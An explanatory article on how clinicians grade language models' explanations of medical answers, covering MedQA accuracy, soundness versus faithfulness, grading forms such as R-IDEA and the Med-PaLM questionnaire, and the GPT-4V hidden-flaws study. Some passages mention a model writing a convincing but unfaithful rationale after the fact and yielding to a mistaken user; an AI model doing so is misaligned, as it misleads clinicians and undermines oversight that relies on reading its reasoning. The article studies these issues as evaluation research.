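# How Clinicians Judge Language Models' Explanations of Correct Medical Answers

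## What does it mean to judge an explanation separately from the answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text from very large collections of text. When someone asks it a medical question, it usually gives an answer, such as a diagnosis, a drug, or a letter on a multiple-choice test, and a written explanation supporting that answer. Many researchers call the explanation a rationale. Anyone with an answer key can mark the answer, but marking the explanation takes medical knowledge, so researchers recruit clinicians to do it.

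An answer and its explanation can deserve different marks. A model may name the right disease but support it with a misread scan, or with an argument that fits a different disease equally well. To catch such cases, a grader has to judge the explanation without giving it credit for the correct answer.

### What an accuracy score counts

Most tests of medical models use examination questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled the best-known set, MedQA, from professional board exams. It has 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese, some asking for a fact and others describing a patient at length. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, describes the task as selecting the most appropriate of four options. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model's choice matches the key, and nothing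 else the model writes affects it. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, consider simple accuracy sufficient for such questions.

In 2020 the best method scored 36.7% on the English MedQA questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Wang and colleagues report that Google's medical model Med-PaLM later scored 67.6% and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%. By April 2026 the testing company Vals AI had stopped adding new models to its *MedQA* leaderboard because scores had saturated. OpenAI's o1 was first with 96.52%, and GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were both within 0.15 of a percentage point of it, which is too small a gap to be a basis for choosing between them.

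A second reason to look past the score comes from work by Alaa and colleagues, cited in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). In that work, a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases, and rankings of models could even reverse between the two. Jiang and colleagues describe scoring the reasoning instead of the answer as the natural response, and they treat reasoning and answers as different things to measure.

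In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried to make it possible to judge explanations separately from answers. They argued that board questions rely on textbook knowledge, which suits models trained on textbooks, while doctors want help with patients who don't match the textbook and want reasons along with the prediction. The team collected 1,524 difficult cases from the journal JAMA and 308 questions from Medbullets, a study site for medical students, each with an explanation by a human expert. The new questions were harder. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 78.63% on four-option MedQA but 67.32% on the JAMA cases. These scores still measure only whether the model chose the right option, so the expert explanations were the more useful addition here, because graders could compare a model's explanation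 with them.

### Explanations written before and after the answer

An explanation can come before or after the answer, and the order affects what a grade can mean. Chen and colleagues used both orders. In one, they told the model to reason step by step through all the choices, then fed all of that text back to it and asked it to choose one. In the other, they gave the model the question and the correct answer and asked why this option was better than the rest.

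Text that a model writes before choosing an answer becomes part of its input, so it can influence the choice. Reasoning first sometimes seems to help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on four-option MedQA from 78.63% to 82.64%, but made almost no difference on the JAMA cases (67.32% without, 67.13% with). Finding out whether a particular explanation influenced a particular answer requires experiments on the model.

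When the researchers supply the answer, the explanation cannot have helped produce it. The exercise tests whether a model can defend someone else's conclusion, roughly as a textbook author does. Chen and colleagues evaluated explanations of this kind. The answers were all correct by design, so the grades don't measure how often the model would have reached them alone. In ordinary use, a user may also ask a model to explain an answer it has already produced. That answer also comes before the explanation, but it is the model's own and may be wrong.

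### Soundness, plausibility and faithfulness

Three different properties can make an explanation "good", and everyday talk runs them together.

An explanation is sound if its facts are right, its steps follow logically, and it supports the answer given. A clinician can check the explanation against the patient's findings, a textbook or an expert's own explanation without knowing anything about the model.

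The standard definitions of the other two terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on software that processes language. It uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

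"Faithfulness" is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component trained to imitate human explanations. Its text may read very well, but it doesn't necessarily describe what the rest of the system did. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes.

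Jacovi and Goldberg worry that people will mistake a convincing explanation for an accurate account of how a model reached its answer. A judge might read a convincing explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe it shows how the program made that prediction. If it doesn't, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation at all. Even an explanation that helps users may not show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

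From this they conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. In their view, human judgement measures plausibility.

A clinician who grades an explanation with the official answer and a reference explanation at hand does more than report whether the text was persuasive. The clinician can also check for errors, such as a wrong drug dose, that are errors however well the text reads. But the grade is still one person's judgment, and any error the clinician misses will count as sound. Clinicians try to judge soundness, but they succeed only to the extent that they aren't swayed by how plausible the explanation seems.

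Clinicians can't tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, which means that it describes how the model reached its answer. A model might recognise a familiar exam question, pick the remembered option and then write a textbook argument for it, which would be sound but unfaithful. It might also accurately report a chain of bad reasoning. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their subject to "expressed" clinical reasoning, the reasoning shown in the response. Researchers who study faithfulness have to use indirect methods because nobody can observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that these methods rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

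### Four combinations of answer and explanation

Researchers mark an answer right or wrong using the answer key and mark its explanation sound or faulty using a threshold they choose for their study, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Sound explanation | Faulty explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right answer** | (a) The option matches the key and the argument for it holds | (b) The option matches the key, but the argument has an error, a gap or a step that does not follow |
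| **Wrong answer** | (c) The argument is defensible, yet the key has another option | (d) The argument fails and so does the answer |

Cases in cell (c) should be rare on exam questions. They arise when the findings in the question favour an option that turns out to be wrong, or when experts could dispute the answer key. They can arise more easily in clinical practice, where there is no list of options and several diagnoses may be reasonable at once.

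If each letter stands for the number of questions in its cell, accuracy is (a + b) / (a + b + c + d), which stays the same when a question moves from (a) to (b). A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly scores 90% whether all 90 explanations are sound or 45 of them are faulty. The share of right answers that come with a faulty explanation, b / (a + b), distinguishes these two cases, but it can't be calculated from an answer key alone.

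The problem grows as models improve. At 96.5% accuracy, nearly all answers are correct and fall in the top row of the table, but the score doesn't measure how many of them have good explanations.

A doctor treating a patient has no answer key, so they have to decide whether to believe the model's answer, and the explanation is often the main basis for that decision. For a single question with a known key, it is hard to dispute that the right answer matters and the explanation doesn't. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that a correct answer without reasons may be less useful than a slightly incomplete one with solid reasons that a clinician can follow up. Even when the answer is correct, a faulty reason can do harm if the doctor relies on it for the next decision.

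### An example: the Argyll Robertson pupil

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind MedQA, report examples of cell (b) in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. In October 2023 and March 2024, they gave 207 picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Their prompt told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, so the explanation came before the choice. Physicians graded each part with the journal's own answer and explanation in front of them. They found a fault in at least one part in 35.5% of the cases that GPT-4V had answered correctly.

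Question 95 was one of those cases. Healthy pupils shrink in bright light and when a person looks at something close. In some patients, they respond poorly or not at all to light but still shrink for a near object, a sign called light-near dissociation. The question involved this sign, and GPT-4V picked the correct diagnosis. But Jin and colleagues report that the model gave no sound reason for rejecting another option, Argyll Robertson pupil, which also produces light-near dissociation but has a very different cause.

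Argyll Robertson pupils are small, and syphilis is a common cause, especially the form that damages the spinal cord. The University of Utah's teaching page *Argyll Robertson Pupil* advises doctors to make the diagnosis only if there is other neurological evidence of syphilis. At least two other conditions share the sign. One is a tonic pupil, also called Adie's pupil, which is caused by a problem with the nerve supply to the iris. According to the University of Utah's *Tonic (Adie) Pupil*, the pupil shrinks slowly for a near object and widens slowly afterwards. Damage to the upper brainstem can also produce the sign, but the University of Utah's *Tectal Pupils* describes pupils that are rather large even in dim light, in patients who have difficulty looking upward.

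So a grader would object that light-near dissociation cannot rule out one diagnosis in favor of the other, because both predict it. A sound explanation has to name a finding on which they differ. To defend a diagnosis of tonic pupil, the explanation could cite the pupil's slow movement or the result of a simple test, in which the doctor puts very dilute pilocarpine drops into both eyes and waits half an hour. A tonic pupil shrinks because it has become oversensitive to the drug. According to the Utah page, a doctor who sees either finding should drop the diagnosis of Argyll Robertson pupil. Large pupils, or the absence of any other sign of syphilis, would also count against it.

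The gap matters because the two diagnoses lead to different care. A patient with a suspected Argyll Robertson pupil needs a blood test for syphilis, while a patient with a tonic pupil can mostly expect reassurance once the doctor has ruled out a wider nerve disorder.

The objection is to an omission, so it could hold even if every sentence the model wrote were true. A reader who had never heard of Argyll Robertson pupils might find the explanation convincing. Under the study's grading guide it would fit the middle label, "Partially Correct", which covers reasoning that reaches its conclusion but skips steps or relies on unsupported assumptions. Jin and colleagues describe the model here as "guessing right". That description is stronger than the grade can support, because the physician found a gap in the soundness of the written argument, which doesn't show whether GPT-4V reached its answer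 by guessing.

Faults in cell (b) can also be plain errors. On question 21, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, and cited several pieces of evidence. But it failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease process.

### Who uses the verdicts

Developers use separate judgments of explanations to find out what to fix. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which an evaluation exposes a weakness and the developer then changes the system. If false statements in the explanations cluster around rare diseases, the developer can connect the model to a database of rare diseases. Developers who looked only at accuracy scores would miss false statements that accompany correct answers.

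Hospitals have to decide which AI models to allow in the clinic, but many doctors already use AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report by Doximity, a network for physicians, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily. Jin and colleagues addressed the hospitals' decision by calling for models to be evaluated on more than multiple-choice accuracy before they enter clinical work. The US National Institutes of Health, whose researchers led the study, publicised it as evidence on the risks and benefits of AI in medical decisions (NIH, 2024). A federal patient-safety site also lists it (AHRQ, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, 2024).

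Medical teachers were grading explanations long before language models existed. One of their tools, IDEA, scores trainees' notes on how they summarise the case, list possible diagnoses, explain their reasoning and deal with alternatives. The last item is meant to catch problems like the Argyll Robertson gap. Models' explanations also matter directly to teachers, because a student who learns from a faulty one may remember the fault along with the right answer. But Jiang and colleagues point out that tools like IDEA generally assume that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned. That assumption was already questionable for trainees, and it is much weaker for a model.

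Researchers who rely on human experts to check model reasoning have the most at stake. Some use clinicians' grades as the standard for automatic scoring. MedThink-Bench, for example, is a set of 500 medical questions with step-by-step explanations by experts. Its developers also provide a method that uses a language model for scoring, which they support by its correlation with clinicians' judgement. If the clinicians all miss the same kind of error, the automatic scores can miss it too. Other researchers hope that experts can supervise a model by reading its reasoning and stepping in when it goes wrong. This requires the reasoning to be faithful as well as sound, and a clinician's grade measures only soundness.

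## What do the grading questionnaires ask?

The forms that researchers use differ considerably in how well they let graders record what an explanation lacks. If a grader notices that an explanation never rules out Argyll Robertson pupil, a form with an item about rejected alternatives lets them mark that gap separately. With a single 1-to-5 score for reasoning, they can only lower the score slightly, and later readers can't tell what was missing. The forms differ partly because several of the best-known ones were originally designed for other purposes, such as grading answers to the public's health questions or the notes of doctors in training.

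### The first questionnaires for language models

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, on the English MedQA questions. They told the model to think step by step, so it wrote out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before picking an option. They considered three skills necessary to answer a medical question: understanding the question, recalling knowledge that it doesn't supply, and making nontrivial reasoning steps. A medical expert on the team read 50 chains of thought and answered six yes/no items about each one: for each skill, whether the text showed evidence of success and whether it showed evidence of failure.

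| Pattern in the chain of thought | 16 right answers | 34 wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Correct reading comprehension | 16 | 29 |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Incorrect reading comprehension | 1 | 17 |

The expert ticked an item if the pattern occurred at least once, so the same text could be ticked for both correct and incorrect reasoning. At least 15 of the 34 texts with wrong answers were ticked for both. A single verdict on the reasoning would have recorded only the good step or only the bad one. Of the 16 texts with right answers, between four and seven contained at least one failure, depending on how many of the failures occurred in the same texts.

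The form is coarse, though, because it gives the same mark to a text with one bad step as to a text with five, and its item on knowledge doesn't distinguish false facts from missing ones. One clinician marked all 50 texts, so the counts reflect only one person's judgment.

Five months later, Singhal and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's Med-PaLM and a longer, twelve-item questionnaire in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. The questionnaire covers the same three skills in the same paired form, an approach they credit to Feng and colleagues. They then held interviews and focus groups with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find out what else to cover, and added items on scientific consensus, harm, completeness and bias.

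| What the clinician judges | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| How the answer relates to scientific and clinical consensus | Aligned; opposed; no consensus exists |
| How severe any harm could be | None; mild or moderate; severe, life-threatening or fatal |
| How likely harm is | A rating of likelihood |
| Evidence of correct comprehension, correct recall and correct reasoning (three items) | Yes or no for each |
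| Evidence of incorrect comprehension, incorrect recall and incorrect reasoning (three items) | Yes or no for each |
| Content that should not be there | No; yes, of little clinical significance; yes, of great clinical significance |
| Content that should be there but is missing | The same three |
| Information that is wrong or inapplicable for some demographic group | Yes or no |

Three clinicians tested draft questionnaires on 25 answers from each set of questions, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. Nine clinicians then graded answers to 140 questions, with one clinician grading each answer. They did not know whether a physician, Med-PaLM or its predecessor Flan-PaLM had written the answers.

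The questions were the kind people type into a search engine, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is. They weren't multiple choice, so the answer and the explanation were the same text. Anyone who uses the form for multiple-choice exam questions has to adapt it. For example, "missing content" could mean a fact that a patient should know or a step needed to justify option B, and graders will mark different things depending on which meaning the instructions specify.

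It helps to record successes and failures separately because one answer can contain both. Clinicians found evidence of correct recall in 95.4% of Med-PaLM's answers, close to the 97.8% for physicians' answers, but they also found evidence of incorrect recall in 16.9% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 3.6% for physicians. At least 12% of Med-PaLM's answers therefore showed evidence of both. A single relevant fact or good step is enough for a "yes" on the items about correct recall and correct reasoning, so high scores on them are weak evidence about the rest of the text, and most of the information comes from the items about failures.

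Med-PaLM did better than Flan-PaLM on one of the two content items and worse on the other. Its answers left out something important 15.1% of the time, compared with about 47% for Flan-PaLM, but 18.7% of them had inappropriate or incorrect content, compared with 16.1%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM wrote longer answers, which left less out but gave it more chances to be wrong. A single quality score would not have shown the two changes separately. The researchers acknowledge that their items are subjective and don't cover everything, and that the harm scale comes from the reporting of incidents during medical care, so its validity for written answers is an open question.

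For the next model, Med-PaLM 2, Google's researchers also had physicians compare two answers to the same question and choose the one with better recall or better reasoning (*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023). Choosing is easier than scoring, but it only ranks the two answers, so the preferred explanation could still be faulty.

### Tools built for human trainees

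Medical teachers use IDEA to grade the hospital admission notes that students write after examining a new patient. The name comes from the tool's four parts: the interpretive summary, the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could account for the problem), the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives, with the reasons they rank lower.

Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) is a 2022 version of IDEA for grading admission notes by residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors still in training. It keeps the four parts, describes in more detail what earns each score, and gives a total from 0 to 10. Graders agreed with one another more closely using R-IDEA than using IDEA. Scoring within each part is coarse. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, for example, clinicians at two US medical schools used R-IDEA on residents' notes and gave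 the differential diagnosis and the explanation of reasoning each a score of 0, 1 or 2.

In their review of such tools, Jiang and colleagues conclude that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. A teacher who uses the score to give feedback also has to assume that the note reflects how the student reasoned. For example, if a note has a good paragraph on why a blood clot in the lung is unlikely, the teacher assumes the student considered the clot and rejected it for those reasons. If the student copied the paragraph from a senior colleague, the score still describes the note accurately, but it is useless for deciding what the student needs to learn.

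The Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART), which teachers use when a trainee presents a case aloud, depends more heavily on the trainee's sincerity. It covers how the trainee gathered information to test particular hypotheses, summed up the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and chose tests worth their cost. The remaining part covers metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which the trainee might show by admitting to being unsure or describing a change of mind. Jiang and colleagues point out that a grader can score this part only by assuming that the speaker is honestly describing their own uncertainty.

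*Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* adapted ART to a practical examination in which students move through simulated clinical tasks. It reduced the scale to 0, 1 and 2, and it removed the metacognition items because a written patient note could not represent metacognition. The problem is worse for a model's explanation, which is also a written text, because a model can easily write that it considered one disease before settling on another, and that sentence is no evidence that it did.

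The Script Concordance Test collects ratings instead of written answers. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* describes items in which the test-taker reads a patient's main complaint and one new piece of clinical data, then rates how likely a particular diagnosis is. An item based on the pupil example might describe a patient with light-near dissociation, name Argyll Robertson pupil as the diagnosis under consideration, and add the finding that the pupils are large. The test-taker marks how this finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). There is no single right answer, and the score depends on how the response compares with those of a panel of experts.

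According to *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, a validation study, performance on the test is clearly related to clinical experience, and the test seems to measure something that the usual exams don't. Interpreting the scores requires less trust than ART does, since there is no account of the test-taker's thinking to believe. We still have to assume that each mark reflects a real judgement about the patient and not, say, a habit of avoiding the middle of the scale.

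Models seem to have such a habit. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these items to ten leading models. The models scored well below the level they usually reach on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely marked a finding as neutral. An explanation that treats every finding as decisive has the same fault, so the result is useful to know about a model that writes explanations. But the test can't grade an explanation, and a clinician can't use a poor score to identify which sentence in a particular text overstates the evidence.

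### R-IDEA scores for models

Of the tools for grading trainees, R-IDEA is the one researchers have applied most directly to language models. Cabral and colleagues (2024) used it to compare GPT-4 with doctors in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*. Their hospital, BIDMC, describes the design in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024). Each of the 20 cases had four stages, starting with the patient's complaint and vital signs. At every stage, the doctors wrote down possible diagnoses and justified them. The 21 attending physicians (fully trained specialists) and 18 residents did one case each, and GPT-4 did all 20 with the same instructions.

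The median scores below come from HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) and the other two rows from the medical news site MDedge.

| | GPT-4, August 2023 | Attending physicians | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median R-IDEA score (range) | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 8 (4–9) |
| Estimated probability of a score of 8 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Responses with some incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

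GPT-4 scored highest on R-IDEA, followed by attendings and then residents. But GPT-4's responses also contained incorrect reasoning most often, about five times as often as the residents', with the attendings' in between. Cabral and colleagues found this discrepancy only because they counted errors separately. R-IDEA gives points for a summary, a list of diagnoses, and reasons for and against them, so a writer who supplies all of these in good order can score high even if some of the reasons are wrong. Fuller responses also contain more statements that could be wrong, which may partly explain why the residents' responses contained incorrect reasoning least often.

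The scores also show a ceiling effect. GPT-4's median score was 10 out of 10, so at least half of its responses got full marks. The scale can't show differences in quality among those responses, and a better model could hardly have scored higher.

GPT-4 had already scored near the top of the R-IDEA scale in 2023, which limits what the scale can contribute to later comparisons. In *Science* in 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published five experiments that compared an advanced model with several hundred physicians. One of the experiments was about the display of reasoning. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model matched or exceeded the physicians at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty. Those results are stronger evidence of progress than a score for displayed reasoning, which had little room left to improve.

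R-IDEA scores don't always cluster near the maximum. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, GPT-4's median score was 7.5 and its highest was 8.0, while the human median was 7.0. A specially trained version of GPT-4 had a median of 8.5. There were only ten results for each version, but they suggest that harder cases or stricter graders can keep scores below the maximum. An R-IDEA score of 8 may therefore mean different things in different studies.

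### The search for a single instrument

In a 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues compared the trainee tools with the newer tests for models and found none that covers clinical reasoning as a whole. This is partly because medical educators have never agreed on a definition of clinical reasoning. The review uses its own definition, which centres on combining and updating information about a patient over time, and divides clinical reasoning into six dimensions.

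Existing tools cover two of these fairly well: how the writer frames the patient's problem and how they choose between diagnoses or treatments. The review relies mainly on one test, TIMER-Eval, for reasoning about the order of events in a patient's record. Measures of uncertainty and counterfactual reasoning are only starting to appear. A counterfactual item changes one detail of a case, and with it the correct diagnosis, to see whether the model's answer changes too. Existing tools cover faithfulness least well.

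The review also warns against choosing an instrument by its name. DR.BENCH, a set of six tasks, has "diagnostic reasoning" in its title, but its developers scored the tasks with automatic measures, such as how many words a model's text shares with a reference text. A model that gives a sound argument in different words could score badly on that measure.

The negative finding depends on the review's definition. The review covers records that build up over many visits, where a later note may overturn an earlier one, whereas an exam question usually presents the patient once. A form that doesn't cover the order of events could still be adequate for judging a model's explanation of an exam answer. One person also screened all the sources and did not keep a full log of the searches, so the review may have missed some instruments. But even for exam questions, none of the forms described so far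 has a separate item on whether the writer's confidence fits the evidence.

The same three researchers have drafted a rubric to fill the gap. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, divide the task into seven domains:

- factual accuracy, including whether statements about the patient have support in the case
- the reasoning process: whether each step has support, whether the whole hangs together, whether it wastes words and whether it leaves out anything critical
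- diagnostic reasoning, from summing up the problem to choosing tests
- reasoning about time
- uncertainty, including whether the model seeks missing information
- safety, including whether the model gives way to a user who is wrong
- communication

Graders score each part from 1 (absent or harmful) to 5 (exemplary), using written descriptions of the scores. For the support behind each step, a 3 allows one or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion, and a 2 means that important conclusions don't follow from the evidence. Under the rubric, a correct answer with invalid or incomplete reasoning should score poorly on the relevant parts. Graders also score safety from 1 to 5, but they separately flag any serious safety error that the case's authors specified in advance. The flag stands even if the average score is high.

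This form has rules for several decisions that other forms leave to the grader. Graders mark a skill "not applicable" if the task gave the model no chance to show it, and "indeterminate" if they can't judge it. A model that omits a required step gets a low score rather than either label. If one mistake affects several parts of an explanation, graders log it once and note which scores it affected, so that nobody later counts it as several mistakes. Before seeing any responses, clinicians must also write down which findings and alternatives matter in the case.

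Jiang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether clinicians using the rubric agree, or whether its scores measure what they should. For now, the rubric is most useful as a list of decisions that every study has to make. It deliberately omits faithfulness, because testing that requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and observing how the model responds.

### One explanation in three formats

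Most grading forms use one of three formats: an overall rating, a rating for each dimension, or a checklist of yes/no items. The format affects how graders record a given fault. One of the chains of thought that Liévin and colleagues published illustrates this.

The question concerns a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia who develops a fever after chemotherapy. It asks which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis: his age, his cytogenetics (the chromosome changes in the cancer cells), his fever and neutropenia (a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells), or the symptoms that first led to the diagnosis. InstructGPT wrote that children with leukaemia generally do better than adults, that the boy's chromosome abnormality goes with a poor prognosis, that fever and neutropenia are signs of infection, and that his first symptoms pointed to advanced disease. It concluded that all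 four factors indicate a poor prognosis and chose cytogenetics, which is correct.

A clinician could object to at least three things here. The text presents the boy's age first as a good sign and then as a bad one. It calls neutropenia a sign of infection, but in this boy chemotherapy is the obvious cause, and the shortage of cells makes infection dangerous. Most importantly, it ends with the right answer, the chromosome abnormality, without giving any reason why that matters more than the other factors, even though that was the question. The same model chose age when the instructions were worded in two other ways.

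Some questionnaires ask for **an overall rating**. The grader scores the explanation on a Likert scale, an ordered scale that might run from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). One grader might give this text a 4 because it reaches the right answer and states the decisive fact. Another might give it a 2 for the contradiction. Both scores are defensible, but a developer couldn't learn from either what to fix. This format is quick and lets clinicians take account of faults the designers didn't anticipate, but graders can end up giving mostly high scores. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators rated how well the two models reasoned about questions from a Spanish exam for specialist training. For five of the six, the most common score for both models was 5. If most explanations get the top mark, the scale can't show whether some are better than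 others.

The 2026 rubric asks for a rating on each dimension. A fairly strict grader might give the leukaemia text a 3 for factual accuracy, a 2 for the support behind its steps, a 3 for coherence and a 2 for completeness. These scores show that most of the trouble is in the argument and less of it is in the facts, which the overall rating couldn't show. They don't identify the sentence at fault. The contradiction about age could lower both support and coherence, and someone who saw only the scores might count it as two problems. Averaging the scores brings back the weakness of the overall rating. These four average 2.5, and so would the scores of a coherent, complete explanation that included a dangerous falsehood.

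The grader also has to decide whether the error about neutropenia is "minor", and can't always tell from the written descriptions. Jin and colleagues used a simpler version of this format to grade GPT-4V part by part, with three labels to choose from.

**Some questionnaires are checklists based on a reference explanation.** An expert writes the explanation, and someone breaks it into points that a grader can mark as present or absent. MedThink-Bench uses such points, and HealthBench does something similar for health conversations. For the leukaemia question, a short checklist might look like this:

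| Checklist item | In InstructGPT's text? |
| --- | --- |
| Links the chromosome abnormality to a poor prognosis | Yes |
| States that children generally do better than adults | Yes |
| Attributes the neutropenia to chemotherapy | No |
| Explains why the chromosome abnormality outweighs the other factors | No |

The fourth item records the most serious fault directly, and a developer can act on it. The second item is a problem because the text gets a "yes" for containing the statement about children, even though a later sentence contradicts it. A grader who follows the list faithfully has nowhere to record that contradiction, or any false statement on a subject that the reference explanation doesn't mention.

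Jiang and colleagues report evidence that this matters beyond invented examples. Ruan and colleagues tested models on long expert-level writing tasks in nine fields, including medicine. On average, the models covered more than two-thirds of the points on the experts' checklists. But coverage was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model can mention everything an expert would and still get much of it wrong.

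Checklists can also underrate a good explanation. A writer might defend cytogenetics by eliminating the other three options, or by citing survival figures for this type of leukaemia, and leave out points that the reference author happened to include. Graders using the 2026 rubric must therefore credit any clinically defensible equivalent. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the personal judgement that yes/no items are supposed to remove.

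Counting points creates another problem if a grader can award the same point more than once. The Clinical Reasoning Task checklist, a tool for trainees, lists 24 things doctors do when they reason through a case. In *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, students earned a point every time they did one of them, including repeats. This may be a fair measure of activity for a student talking through a case, but a language model can write at any length and would gain points by writing more.

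Jiang and colleagues recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, with one set of yes/no items for what a good explanation has to include and another for what it must not contain. Liévin and colleagues used a rough form of this in 2022, with three patterns of success and three of failure. For the leukaemia question, the second set would need an item such as "treats the boy's age as a sign of poor prognosis". Whoever writes the list has to foresee that mistake before reading any model's response, or leave space for graders to report unlisted errors.

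## How often does a correct answer come with a faulty explanation?

In the earliest count, from Liévin and colleagues' 2022 study, between 25% and 44% of the 16 correct answers came with at least one failure in the chain of thought. That is a small sample from an early model, so it can't settle much. Later teams graded more answers from better models and found rates from 1% to 35.5%. Much of that variation comes from what each team asked its graders to look for.

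### GPT-4V and the picture quiz

Jin and colleagues found the highest of these rates, 35.5%, in the GPT-4V study that supplied the Argyll Robertson example. They used the 207 most recent picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, an online quiz with five options per question. The questions varied a lot in difficulty, and the share of the journal's online users who chose the right option ranged from 28% to 88%.

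A medical student sorted the questions into nine specialties, and the team recruited one physician for each. The physicians first answered the questions in their own field, once from memory and once with outside resources such as internet searches. Then they rated GPT-4V's image description, medical knowledge and reasoning separately as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had to give a reason for any rating below correct.

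GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% with outside resources. The difference between GPT-4V and the physicians working from memory was not statistically significant.

GPT-4V's accuracy of 81.6% on 207 questions means it answered 169 correctly. The physicians found a fault in the explanations for about 60 of those answers. That leaves about 109 questions, or 53% of the total, that GPT-4V answered and explained correctly.

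| Part of the explanation | Share of right answers with a fault | Approximate number out of 169 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image description | 27.2% | 46 |
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| At least one part | 35.5% | 60 |

The rates for the three parts add up to 48.5%, more than the overall 35.5%, because some explanations failed in more than one part. An explanation with a bad image description and bad reasoning counts in both of those rows but only once in the last row. The 60 faulty explanations had about 82 faulty parts in total, so between 11 and 22 explanations must have had more than one. Some overlap is expected because the reasoning was supposed to build on the other two parts.

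About three-quarters of the faulty explanations had a fault in the image description. Without the image descriptions, the physicians would have found faults in the explanations for 21 to 36 of the right answers, or 12% to 21%. This range is probably better for comparing GPT-4V with models that answered text-only questions.

The 35.5% also includes both small slips and serious errors. An image description could get "Partially Correct" for missing minor details. For reasoning, the guide describes "Incorrect" as severely flawed reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion. That hardly fits a correct answer, so the reasoning faults in the table are probably almost all milder.

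On the other hand, the physicians may have missed some faults. Jin and colleagues found that, across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found hidden flaws more often (rank correlation of about 0.92). They suggest that the ability to find a flawed explanation may go with the ability to answer the question, in which case stronger graders would have produced a rate above 35.5%. But there were only nine physicians and each graded different questions, so GPT-4V may have written worse explanations in some fields. In the main analysis, one physician judged each case, although a second physician regraded the 34 internal medicine cases with moderate to substantial agreement.

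### How a right answer survives a misread picture

One reason a model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly may be that the patient's history and the list of options are often enough. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 51 questions in sample US licensing exams and gave the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. It still answered 33 of them correctly.

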